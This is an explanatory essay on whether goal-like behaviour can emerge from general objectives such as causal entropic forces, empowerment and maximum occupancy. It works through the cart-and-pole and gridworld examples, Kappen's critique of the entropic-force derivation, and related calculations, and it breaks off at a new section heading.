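# Can goal-like behaviour emerge from a general objective such as keeping options open?

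## What does it mean to act towards a goal that nobody specified?

Most artificial agents work towards an outcome that a person chose. A programmer defines a score for winning a game or keeping a pole upright, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Since the mid-2000s, some researchers have instead given an agent only a general quantity to maximise, such as the variety of futures still open to it, and watched what it does.

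Behaviour that arises from a general objective often looks purposeful. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) simulated a cart with a pole hanging straight down from it. Their program pushed only the cart, calculating each push from the variety of future paths open to the cart and pole together. The calculation included no preferred angle for the pole, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, which is the task engineers usually set for this machine.

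Goal-like behaviour without a specified goal would be useful in practice because writing a good score by hand takes prior knowledge and sometimes delicate design (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*). Even for a robot vacuum cleaner, the designer could reward the weight of the dust, its volume, the energy saved or some mixture of these (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*). There is also a biological reason to look for such behaviour. Natural selection gives an animal very sparse feedback, and a single wrong move can kill it, so Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, looked for a quantity that could guide an organism where it has no specialised drive yet.

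### Describing the cart and pole

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents use scores to improve their behaviour. An *agent* is whatever picks the actions, and it need not have a mind. The *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next. For the cart and pole, Klyubin and colleagues use the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The version built by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues has five actions: a big or small push to either side, and no push. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might give a big push to the left a probability of 0.8 when the pole leans ten degrees left. The physics of the cart and hinge then determines the next state, either exactly or with some randomness.

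A *reward* is a number attached to each step. Jung and colleagues used one for a related machine, a pole fixed to a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent received a penalty of 1 at each step, which dropped nearly to zero only when the pole was almost exactly upright and almost still. This is a *specified goal*, meaning that the designer directly scores the outcome they want.

The agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it looks. A designer can set it to a fixed number of steps or use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives each later step less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as the same reward now, and one 460 steps away counts for about a hundredth as much. With a factor of 0.9, a reward seven steps away already counts for less than half. The horizon matters for the pole because lifting it takes time. Wissner-Gross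 and Freer report interesting behaviour when the horizon was longer than the time the pole would need to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

### Measuring variety and control

An agent without a specified goal still needs something to maximise, and researchers usually build that something from two quantities in information theory.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is on average. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit, and four give two bits. An outcome that is certain gives zero, and a choice with chances of 90% and 10% gives 0.47 bits, because the result is mostly predictable. The same formula applies to whole sequences. A cart that makes ten fair choices between left and right, each leading somewhere different, has 1,024 equally likely paths, so its *path entropy* is ten bits.

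Variety of this kind can occur without control. On a panel where the left button always lights a red lamp and the right button always lights a green one, a person who presses at random produces one bit of variety in the lamps, all of it caused by the presses. If the wires are cut and one lamp or the other lights at random, the lamps still show one bit of variety, but the buttons no longer affect them.

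The two panels differ in *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that remains once one knows the action: I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A). The working panel gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the dead one gives 1 − 1 = 0. If the wiring works nine times out of ten and lights the wrong lamp otherwise, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47, or about half a bit. A person who always presses the left button sends no information even through a perfect panel, so researchers measure potential control by the largest mutual information that any pattern of presses could achieve. *Empowerment* is that maximum for an agent's actions and its later observations.

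*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a check against the common mistake of treating change as control. The test system changes state as it runs, but the agent has only one available action, so it cannot steer those changes. Its empowerment is zero bits over one, two and three steps.

Information entropy is easy to confuse with thermodynamic entropy because they share a name and much of a formula. Thermodynamic entropy counts, roughly, the microscopic arrangements a physical system could have while looking the same from outside, and the second law holds that it does not fall in a closed system. Information entropy applies to any set of probabilities, including those of lamps and future journeys, and no general law makes it increase. It also doesn't measure energy use. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, similarly criticise empowerment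 and related measures for quantifying the informational benefit but leaving out the energy needed to obtain it.

Wissner-Gross and Freer use the notation of thermodynamics, multiplying their path entropy by Boltzmann's constant and scaling the resulting force by a "causal path temperature". But that temperature is a free parameter, and the probabilities belong to future paths, whereas thermodynamics uses present arrangements. The second law therefore does not predict that a real cart left to itself will lift its pole. According to *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (Physics Today, 2013), the models are descriptive rather than explanatory and provide no evidence that a force maximising future arrangements exists. This matters less for the question of goals, because a programmer can build an agent that maximises path entropy whether or not such a force exists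 in nature.

### Three general objectives

The idea behind all this work predates the mathematics. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces it to a maxim of the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick who knows nothing about the kicker's habits, so he stands in the middle of the goal, where he can still go either way.

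Researchers have turned the maxim into several *general objectives*, quantities to maximise that name no particular outcome. Three of them matter most here:

- A *causal entropic force* pushes a system towards present states from which its future paths are most varied.
- An agent that maximises *empowerment* moves to states from which its actions could have the most control over what it later observes.
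- An agent that follows the *maximum occupancy principle* picks the policy that makes its own future behaviour, meaning its actions and the states they lead to, as varied as possible, with later steps discounted.

Empowerment, path entropy and maximum occupancy are different objectives, and they assign different values to a panel whose buttons do nothing but whose lamps flicker at random. The panel has zero empowerment because pressing the buttons has no effect. Each flicker adds one bit of path entropy. Under maximum occupancy, the panel can be worth two bits a step if the designer gives actions and states equal weight, with one bit from pressing the useless buttons at random and one from the lamps.

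All three are forms of *intrinsic motivation*. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities with which states follow one another, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. A point awarded for an upright pole is extrinsic, since its value stays the same however the agent behaves and whatever it learns. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats empowerment and maximum occupancy as two versions of one idea, the pursuit of variety under some constraint. Empowerment is also used beyond simple test systems. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls it a "goal-agnostic" measure of capability, and notes that researchers have used it both to train agents and to gauge the power of agents built on large language models.

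### What nobody specified

Jung and colleagues tested their weak-motored pole twice, once with a penalty for not being upright and once with empowerment alone. The two agents behaved almost identically, rocking the pole back and forth to gather energy, then bringing it up and balancing it. An observer who saw only the motion would have struggled to tell which agent had the specified goal. We therefore use a separate term, *goal-like behaviour*, for behaviour that reaches or keeps some outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances, whatever its cause.

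An agent with a conventional reward can also act towards a goal that nobody specified. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a cart-and-pole agent on a reward of 1 for every step before failure, where failure meant hitting the edge of the track or letting the pole lean more than 36 degrees. Every permitted angle earned the same reward, but the agent still held the pole close to vertical because that position is furthest from failure. Unspecified outcomes are therefore not unique to intrinsic motivation. General objectives differ from this reward in that the designer does not score even survival.

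In these systems, nobody named the outcome, but the program did maximise something and the agent does have a goal. Descriptions of these systems tend to confuse having no named outcome with maximising nothing or having no goal.

The program always maximises something. Wissner-Gross and Freer describe agents that act to maximise the diversity of future paths. Jung and colleagues concede that a learning algorithm must be told what to optimise, and they always tell theirs to optimise empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say they abandon reward maximisation, but they abandon only extrinsic reward, and their agent still maximises a discounted sum. Wissner-Gross said of his software in an interview with Inside Science, "It actually self-determines what its own objective is," but he and Freer chose the objective, and the software found an outcome that served it.

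The agent does have a goal, since maximising variety or control is itself a goal in the ordinary sense, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call it one. It is harder to say whether keeping the pole upright, or getting the food that one of their agents fetches when its energy runs low, is also a goal. If so, it is an *instrumental goal*, pursued because it serves a further end, and variety is the *terminal goal*, pursued for its own sake. To find out, one has to change the agent's circumstances and see what it still pursues, because watching the behaviour alone will not settle the question.

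### What "emerge" means

Papers in this field constantly describe behaviour as "emerging". The word need only mean that the behaviour follows from the objective together with the agent's body and its world, and that nobody wrote it into the objective. It need not imply anything close to magic.

An example is a corridor of five cells with a pit at each end. At every step, a walker moves one cell left or right with equal chance. A walker that falls into a pit stays there, so the pit is an *absorbing state*, the usual way of modelling death or failure. For each starting cell, we can list the possible paths and compute their entropy in bits.

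| Steps counted | Cell 1, beside a pit | Cell 2 | Cell 3, the middle | Cell 4 | Cell 5, beside a pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 2 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |

Over one step, every cell is as good as any other. Over three steps, the pits matter. Half of all walks from cell 1 fall into a pit on the first step and then have only one way to continue, while all eight sequences of moves from the middle remain distinct. An agent that maximises three-step path entropy will therefore go to the middle, and will return if pushed away. This behaviour is goal-like, even though the objective doesn't mention the middle or the pits.

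The agent's behaviour depends on its world. If the right-hand pit were two cells further away, cells 4 and 5 would be as good as cell 3. In an endless corridor, every cell would score three bits and the preference would disappear. The same thing happens in the full-scale theories. The force that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe vanishes where the dynamics are the same at every position, and an agent under the maximum occupancy principle wanders at random in open space with few constraints. The agent's body matters as much as its world. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that an agent's actual empowerment depends on both, and a walker with legs long enough to step across the pits would have no reason to keep to the middle.

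A general objective therefore cannot produce every goal, only the outcomes that the dynamics happen to favour. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pole at some slanting angle. They make the same point about mazes, where the layout does not determine the location of the exit.

A designer can leave an outcome out of the objective and still do much to select it, for example by deciding which states are dead ends. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues decided that a pole leaning more than 36 degrees would be in a state with no way out. Kiefer argues that their agents' apparent purposefulness depends on a survival constraint hidden in how the model divides the system into actions and states.

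## How did a force towards varied futures balance a pole, and does its derivation hold?

A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this kind of pull an *entropic force* and write it as F = T ∇S. Here T is temperature, S is entropy, and ∇S is the gradient, which gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this formula but based the entropy on the paths a system could follow from now on, rather than the arrangements open to it now.

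### Grouping futures by where they start

The calculation begins with all the paths a system could take during a fixed time τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the horizon. For the cart and pole, one path is a full record of the positions and momenta of both over that time. Wissner-Gross and Freer put two paths in the same group if they begin in the same present state. Each group X therefore stands for one present state and all the futures that lead out of it, and its entropy is

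S(X, τ) = −k_B Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X).

Pr(path | X) is the probability of a path given its starting state. Real paths vary continuously, so the original formula has an integral in place of the sum. Boltzmann's constant k_B and the natural logarithm ln only change the units, which makes this the same path entropy as in the corridor with two pits. The force is then

F(X, τ) = T_c ∇S(X, τ).

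The "causal path temperature" T_c sets how strong the force is for a given difference in variety. T_c and τ are the only free parameters in the formula, although a simulation also needs bodies, boundaries and a source of randomness.

Wissner-Gross and Freer name three limits in which the force vanishes. One is the endless corridor from the first section, where every position is alike. Another is a horizon that shrinks to zero, which leaves the paths no time to separate. The third is a system and surroundings that are both deterministic, since every state then has exactly one future and an entropy of zero.

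The calculation therefore needs noise. Wissner-Gross and Freer supply it with an imaginary heat bath, which gives the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. The kicks come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a friction term acts alongside them. The kicks act only on the parts that the entropic force will push, which in the pole experiment means the cart and not the pole. The imagined futures leave out the entropic force itself, so they show what could happen to a cart moved by random kicks, not what would happen if the force kept pushing it towards variety.

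With the intervals short enough, the gradient reduces to an average over first kicks:

F = −(2T_c / T_r) Σ f(0) Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where f(0) is the first kick on a path and T_r is the temperature of the bath. Wissner-Gross and Freer read this as an average of short-term directions, with each direction weighted by the variety of long-term paths it makes reachable. The variety includes the motion of every part of the system, even the parts that the force never touches. This is how the pole's future can affect a push on the cart.

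A program cannot list every continuous path, so it has to sample them. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could use Monte Carlo sampling, which means simulating random futures, in a learned model of its world. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) gives a full recipe and applies it to groups of simulated discs. The program runs many random walks from a disc's present position while holding the other discs still. It scores each walk, divides the score by the average score, and multiplies the walk's first kick by the logarithm of that ratio. The push is the average of these weighted kicks, scaled by T_c / T_r. The disc moves slightly, and the program runs new walks from the new position.

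### The four simulations

In the simplest test, the force acted in both directions on a particle in a two-dimensional box, and the particle moved to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is furthest from the walls, so random motion from there can take the most varied paths. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would also have drifted to the centre over time, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started.

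The explanation for the second test, the cart and pole, is similar. A raised pole can reach any other angle with little further energy, while a hanging pole first has to be lifted. Whirling the pole in one direction would also take it through every angle, but Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that this would restrict the variety of its angular momentum. They also compare the balanced pole's wobble to the slight swaying of a person standing still. They acknowledge that their explanations for the box and the pole are heuristic, and they don't derive either from the formula.

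The other two tests copied experiments on animals. The tool puzzle resembles tests given to chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stands for the animal and a small disc for a possible tool, while a second small disc rests inside a tube too narrow for the large one. The entropic force acted only on the large disc. The large disc struck the first small disc, which entered the tube and knocked the second one loose. The large disc could then push the freed disc around directly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as a sort of "play".

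The cooperation puzzle is based on tests in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope together to bring an object within reach. In the puzzle, two discs sat in separate compartments, each beside a lightweight handle. A string joined the handles and ran around a movable bar, which held a third disc out of reach. A separate entropic force acted on each of the first two discs. They first lined up and then pushed down on the handles together, which drew the third disc towards them until both could touch it. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, retrieving the third disc gave the other two access to a greater variety of paths.

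Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems when two conditions were met. The energy k_B T_c, which sets the strength of the force, had to exceed the typical energy of the system's own motion. For the pole, that is the energy needed to lift it. The horizon also had to be longer than the typical time of the system's motion. With too weak a force or too short a horizon, the pole would have stayed hanging.

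### What the puzzles already contained

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the box and the pole as illustrations, and the other two because tool use and cooperation are among the abilities that one theory of human evolution singles out. All four produced results worth reporting, so they don't show how often the method would work as well on a puzzle picked at random.

A commenter in *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a 2013 discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, made the sharper complaint that one runs a simulation, sees where the discs end up, and only then labels them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food, so that the result looks like something an intelligent creature would want. This is partly unfair to the tool puzzle, because its layout and roles came from an existing type of animal experiment. But the layout does contribute a lot to the result. The large disc is too big to enter the tube,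 while the small one fits, so hitting the small disc into the tube is the obvious way to disturb whatever lies inside.

The objective also contributes to this behaviour. The path entropy includes the motion of every disc, so a disc stuck in a tube adds little variety and a loose one adds a lot. The program has no explicit instruction to free the disc, but it does count the variety that a freed disc would add. If it had counted only the large disc's own movements, releasing the other disc would have increased the path entropy much less, and only through later collisions between them.

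In the cooperation puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer set the masses and drag so that pulling both ends together moved the object with much more force than pulling one end, or pulling at different times. They also placed the two discs unevenly at the start, so that one disc would lose the string unless both began pushing at the right moment. The uneven start made the task harder and the discs' success more impressive. The choice of masses and drag made the task easier and the success less impressive, because it made cooperation useful when they could equally have chosen values that made it useless.

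### Kappen's objection

The force can be real even if a designer builds all of this into a puzzle. A more serious objection is that the force may be zero. Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysics researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argued this in *Comment* (Kappen, 2013), soon after the article appeared. He considers any system whose next state depends only on its present state, plus random noise, which mathematicians call a first-order Markov process. Wissner-Gross and Freer make the same assumption when they write the probability of a path as a product of the probabilities of its steps.

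In such a process, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the average uncertainties at each step. In the corridor with pits, for example, the first move of a walker starting beside a pit carries one bit of uncertainty. Half the time the walker falls in and no uncertainty remains, so the second and third moves add half a bit each on average, which gives the two bits in the earlier table. A walker that starts in the middle cannot fall in within two moves, so each of its three moves adds a full bit, for a total of three.

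The pits matter because they switch off the randomness. Kappen also considers noise that is the same everywhere. If one step adds a Gaussian kick with variance ν, his formula gives its entropy as ½ ln(2πν) + ½, which depends only on the size of the noise. The present state determines where the bell curve is centred, but shifting the curve does not change its entropy. Every step therefore contributes the same entropy from every state, and the total is the same wherever the path begins. The total has no gradient, so F = 0. Kappen notes that this result holds however short the time steps are, and that the four published examples all have noise of this kind. He concludes that the theory cannot explain the behaviour in those examples.

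The formula for the average over first kicks leads to the same conclusion more directly. A Gaussian kick to the left is exactly as likely as an equal kick to the right. Every future that begins with a left kick therefore has an equally likely partner that begins with an equal right kick and continues with the same later kicks. The formula gives both futures the same weight, so their opposite first kicks cancel. This holds even if one future raises the pole and the other leaves it hanging, because the formula weights each path by its probability, regardless of where it leads.

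A small nudge sends an upright pole somewhere very different but barely moves a hanging one. Because unstable motion magnifies small differences in this way, the uncertainty about the pole's final state can depend heavily on where it starts. A complete path, however, already includes the effect of each kick at the moment it happens. The later magnification follows from what is already in the path, so it adds no further entropy to the path as a whole.

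### Possible ways out

Kappen considers several ways the force might still arise, beginning with continuous time. As the time step shrinks towards zero, so does the variance of each kick, and the entropy of a single step falls without limit. The path entropy therefore has no finite value. A common remedy is *relative entropy*, which measures how far the probabilities of paths under one dynamics differ from those under a reference dynamics. In Kappen's setting, it equals half the squared difference between the two drifts, divided by the noise variance, averaged over paths and added up over time. Control theorists already use this expression as a cost of steering.

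Relative entropy does depend on the starting state, and Kappen accepts that its gradient might produce the reported force. But it requires a choice of reference dynamics, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify, and different references would generally give different forces. Using relative entropy therefore adds a design choice to a theory whose appeal was that it had only two free parameters.

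The next possibility is that some variables are hidden. The visible variables may then no longer form a first-order Markov process, because their past can carry information about the hidden ones. In that case, the sum over steps no longer applies. Kappen thinks hidden variables might account for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not for the box or the pole, where he sees no variables that could be hidden. Even for the puzzles, this explanation fits poorly with the published definition, because Wissner-Gross and Freer measure variety over all the system's degrees of freedom.

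Kappen agrees that the entropy can depend on the starting state if walls absorb the paths that hit them, because the probabilities of the remaining paths no longer add up to one. In that case, the behaviour would come entirely from the system's interaction with its walls. He rules this out because he reads the collisions in all the examples as elastic, meaning that objects bounce off without losing energy.

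### A two-step walk on five sites

A small example shows how much the entropy of paths depends on how a wall is treated. A walker stands on one of five sites in a row and takes two steps, each left or right with equal chance. Each cell gives the entropy, in bits, of the walker's possible paths under one of three rules for what happens at the ends of the row.

| Rule at the wall | Site 1, an end | Site 2 | Site 3, the middle | Site 4 | Site 5, an end |
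|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike out every path that leaves the row | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | 1 |
| A step into the wall leaves the walker in place | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The walker bounces back to the neighbouring site | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Under the first rule, all four paths from the middle survive, which gives a path entropy of two bits. From an end site, only the two paths that start inward survive, which gives one bit if these paths are equally likely. Path entropy therefore rises towards the middle, and the force points that way. Under the second rule, a walker at an end site also has four distinct paths: it can stay twice, stay and then move inward, move inward and come back, or move inward twice. Every site then has a path entropy of two bits, so there is no force.

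The bouncing rule also creates a slope, because a walker at the end lands on the same neighbouring site whichever way it steps, so two different pushes produce the same recorded path. If the record also showed whether the walker touched the wall, the paths would be distinct and every site would have two bits. Kappen relies on a similar point when he treats an elastic collision as the mirror image of a path that never hit anything. His argument fits Wissner-Gross and Freer's definition of a path, which includes momentum as well as position, because the two together are normally enough to tell a bounced path from an unbounced one.

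It is less clear that Kappen's reading of the walls fits their derivation. Wissner-Gross and Freer give probability zero to any path that leaves the allowed region, which seems to match the first rule in the table. They never call the collisions elastic in the main article. They leave the details of each simulated system to a supplement, and the simulations need not use the same collision rule as the derivation. Kappen's result applies in full if the collisions are elastic, but if paths that leave the region are excluded, the force is real and comes from the boundary.

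A force from the boundary would fit the published explanation of the box, which already refers to the distance from the walls, but would fit the explanation of the pole poorly. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain the swing-up by how easily a raised pole reaches other angles, without reference to the ends of the track. If the force comes entirely from the boundary, they need a different explanation of why the pole rises.

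Striking out paths also creates a problem in the derivation. When the starting point shifts, the path entropy can change because some paths gain probability at the expense of others, or because the total probability of the counted paths changes. Wissner-Gross and Freer drop the second contribution on the grounds that paths outside the region have zero probability. This is harmless if every path ends inside the region, because the total is then always 1. But if paths that leave the five-site row are struck out, the total is 1 for the middle site, ¾ for its neighbours and ½ for the ends. The total then depends on the starting point, so the dropped term is not zero.

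One could rescale the surviving probabilities to add up to one again, as the table does in its first row. But the walker would then no longer take plain Gaussian steps, because close to a wall the surviving paths mostly begin by heading away from it. The last stage of the derivation assumes plain Gaussian steps. As written, the argument is consistent when no probability escapes, but the force vanishes in that case. The argument needs repair to cover the case where the force could exist. Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply to Kappen.

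### Why a program can still find a force

The simulated pole could still have risen, because a program that estimates the force from samples may compute a quantity other than the exact path entropy, and that quantity can have a slope.

The exact theory requires the probability of each sampled walk, which is hard to compute. For groups of discs, Hornischer and colleagues replace this probability with the walk's radius of gyration, a measure of how widely its positions spread around their average. In the published version of their study, *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019) explain that a walk tends to stay compact near an obstacle and stretch out in open space. Their discs therefore respond to room for movement.

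On the five sites, this substitution brings back the force that the exact calculation removed. Suppose again that a step into the wall leaves the walker in place, so that every site has two bits of path entropy. The squared spread of a walk is the average squared distance of its positions, including the start, from their mean. From site 1, walks that begin inward have an average squared spread of 0.44, while those that begin with a step into the wall average 0.11. From site 2, the averages are 0.44 for walks that begin towards the middle and 0.22 for the others. From the middle, both directions average 0.44. An agent that favours first steps leading to widely spread walks will go to the middle and stay near it, even though path entropy is the same at every site.

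The two calculations differ because entropy depends only on the number of distinct paths and how likely each is, while spread depends on how far the paths reach. "Keep many options open" could mean either. The explanation of the pole refers to the angles it could easily reach, which sounds much closer to spread than to entropy. A program that rewarded spread could well lift a pole, but Kappen's proof would not apply to it.

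*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* also changes the theory, by treating the causal entropic principle as a description of an observer's ignorance about which path an agent will take. The observer assigns the same probability to every available future path, so the chance of a next move is proportional to the number of futures that follow from it. On the five-site row, with paths that leave struck out, a walker on site 2 has one two-step future that begins with a move to the end and two that begin with a move to the middle. The observer therefore expects it to move to the middle two times out of three. This preference comes from the equal probabilities, so no physical force has to push the walker.

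Independent tests of the original simulations are scarce. Hornischer and colleagues found that their discs formed chains and then cells as the imagined walks grew longer, which differs from the four results in the original article. The GitHub user dyth tried to reproduce the particle in a box in a code project begun in 2017, but warns that the code does not do so reliably. In one example the particle moves against the expected direction, which dyth attributes to a bug. The program also steers towards the most likely end point of its random walks instead of weighting first kicks by the variety that follows, so its failure is weak evidence about the original method. Neither project includes the cart and pole.

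### A law of physics or a way to steer machines?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the work for a different reason in the *New Yorker* in 2013. *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) reports their charge that the physics is "made up", since real particles do not obviously look ahead and seek varied futures. The science writer Philip Ball had defended the work, and he reconsidered it in this blog post soon after their attack.

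Ball replies that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed some rule, whether or not it does, as cosmologists and string theorists do all the time. He says this helps to separate what is essential to a phenomenon from what is not. He also thinks this rule is well motivated, because physicists already add up all the possible paths of a photon, and some have used maximum entropy production as a criterion for systems away from equilibrium. Davis attributes the disagreement to their disciplines. He thinks physicists like a short equation that produces something resembling intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about brevity.

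Ball found the article sober, but thought a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, made exaggerated comparisons with animals and exaggerated claims about practical uses. His defence of the physics as a thought experiment answers the charge that the force is invented. It is weaker against Kappen, because a thought experiment still has to get the consequences of its imaginary force right. If that force is zero in the chosen examples, it cannot explain what happened in them.

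Another physicist questioned whether the idea was new. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, states that he had published the main relations a decade earlier, and sets four of his equations beside four of Wissner-Gross and Freer's. The pairs look alike: in both theories, a force equals a temperature multiplied by a gradient of entropy, and expands into a sum of forces weighted by p ln p. But Canessa's sums run over the states a system can be in, and they contain no time horizon. Wissner-Gross and Freer also present the general link between force and entropy as existing physics and cite earlier work for it. They added the step from present states to future paths, which Canessa's equations don't include and which Kappen criticises.

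As a claim about physics, the causal entropic force is therefore poorly supported. Wissner-Gross and Freer hoped for a potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour, but they offer only simulations and no measurement of such a force in nature. Under the conditions they describe, the derivation produces the force only through the effect of the boundaries.

The claim about control is weaker and easier to defend. It is only that a program can produce useful behaviour in some systems by sampling random futures and favouring first moves that lead to a wide range of them. This needs no new law, and the discs of Hornischer and colleagues are an example. But the designer has to state exactly what the program counts. "Variety of future paths" could mean the exact entropy, the spread of sampled walks or the number of paths that avoid a wall, and these lead to different behaviour in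 the five-site row.

One way to restore a dependence on the starting state is to measure the effect of a deliberate push. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) describe a "kicked" variant of causal entropic forcing, in which an action kicks the system at the start of each path. The variant measures the most information that this kick could carry into the states that follow, which makes it a special case of a generalised form of empowerment. They show that, for small kicks, this quantity depends on how sensitive the later motion is to the agent's actions. A pole near the top of its swing is very sensitive to a kick, so its starting state matters again. Their calculation also includes noise in observing the later states, so the agent never has the perfect record of its path that Kappen's argument requires. But an agent that maximises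 this quantity seeks control over its future, whereas the original force was meant to favour variety from any source.

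## What does an agent do when it seeks only control over its future?

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control, and in 2008 they studied it as a possible general drive for animals and robots. For a state s and a horizon of n steps, it is

E(s) = max I(A; O | s) = max [H(O | s) − H(O | A, s)].

A is a sequence of n actions, and O is what the agent observes after the last one. The term in brackets is the mutual information from the first section, and the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences.

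The formula measures what the agent could do from s, regardless of what it then does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell". The formula also assumes that the agent commits to all n actions before it observes anything. To turn the measure into behaviour, they add a rule. For each action available now, the program predicts the next state and computes its empowerment, and the agent takes the action that leads to the highest value. This rule is *greedy*, meaning that it chooses one step at a time without a longer plan.

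### Actions as messages

The formula comes from communication engineering, where it gives the *capacity* of a channel, the most information it can carry per use. Here the agent is at both ends of the channel. It sends a message through the world by acting and receives it, perhaps with errors, through its sensors. If eight action sequences lead to eight distinguishable observations, the channel can carry three bits, but it carries nothing if they all lead to the same observation. In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

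With noise, outcomes overlap, so counting them no longer works. The usual method is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, which produces an average mix of outcomes. For each sequence, it then computes a number d that measures how much the sequence's outcomes differ from the mix. It multiplies the sequence's probability by e^d and rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. This shifts probability from sequences that duplicate others to sequences with distinctive outcomes. The algorithm repeats these steps until its estimate of the capacity stops changing.

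Jung and colleagues show why the reweighting matters with an example in which an agent has 100 actions, 99 leading to one state and the last leading to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, as if it had almost no choice. The first round of the algorithm multiplies the probability of each of the 99 duplicates by 1/0.99 and that of the odd action by 100. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half and the duplicates share the other half. The capacity is one bit, which is correct for a choice between two outcomes.

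Dead ends create the same problem. In another of the paper's examples, a state offers two distinct outcomes, but most long action sequences end in an absorbing state. Over five steps, choosing actions at random gives the equivalent of only 1.14 distinct outcomes, while empowerment still gives two. The absorbing state itself has zero empowerment at every horizon, because the agent's actions there have no effect.

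### A room of 25 cells

In a room of five by five cells, an agent can move at each step to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Over two steps it has 25 action sequences from every cell, but the number of cells it can reach depends on where it starts. From the centre it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only six, which gives 2.58 bits.

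Now suppose the nine cells in the middle become slippery. Whatever the agent chooses there, it is equally likely to stay put or slide in any of the four directions, with a one in five chance of each outcome. The table gives the two-step empowerment on both floors. The last column gives the path entropy for an agent that picks its actions at random, where a path is the sequence of cells it visits.

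| Starting cell | Empowerment, firm floor | Empowerment, slippery middle | Path entropy, either floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.96 |
| Edge, next to a corner | 3.00 | 2.81 | 3.81 |
| Middle of an edge | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| Diagonally next to the centre | 3.46 | below 0.8 | 4.48 |
| Directly next to the centre | 3.58 | below 0.4 | 4.56 |
| Centre | 3.70 | 0 | 4.64 |

Path entropy doesn't change, because the slippery floor randomises the agent's moves in the same way the agent was already doing. Empowerment at the centre falls to zero, because both steps from there begin on a slippery cell. An agent that seeks varied paths would still go to the centre, but one that seeks empowerment would now stop at the middle of an edge.

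While an agent is still learning how its world works, avoiding noise can keep it away from places where it would have had plenty of control. It may predict poorly in a place it has hardly visited and mistake its own ignorance for noise.

On the firm floor, the greedy agent walks to the centre and stays there, because every neighbouring cell scores lower. It never uses the 13 options that attracted it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) makes a similar point that agents that do use their options may remain in a small area with many states to switch between. Once either kind of agent has found such a place, it has no reason to explore the rest of the world.

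The preference for the centre also depends on the horizon and on what the agent observes. With eight steps, the agent can reach all 25 cells from anywhere, so every cell scores 4.64 bits and the agent has no reason to move. If the agent senses only which column it is in, the middle of the top edge scores as high as the centre, because it can reach all five columns within two steps from either cell.

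Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment in a room of the same size, with a taxi and a passenger. Walls blocked some routes, and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The centre again scored high and the corners low. However, a waiting passenger raised the value of its own cell and of cells up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger was one more way to affect the world. The passenger made no difference beyond the three-step horizon. With the passenger on board, the destination gained value in the same way. A taxi driver would head for the same places, although deliveries earned no reward here. Part of the destination's gain arose because the simulation ended the episode after a delivery and returned the taxi to the centre.

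### Why an upright pole scores highly

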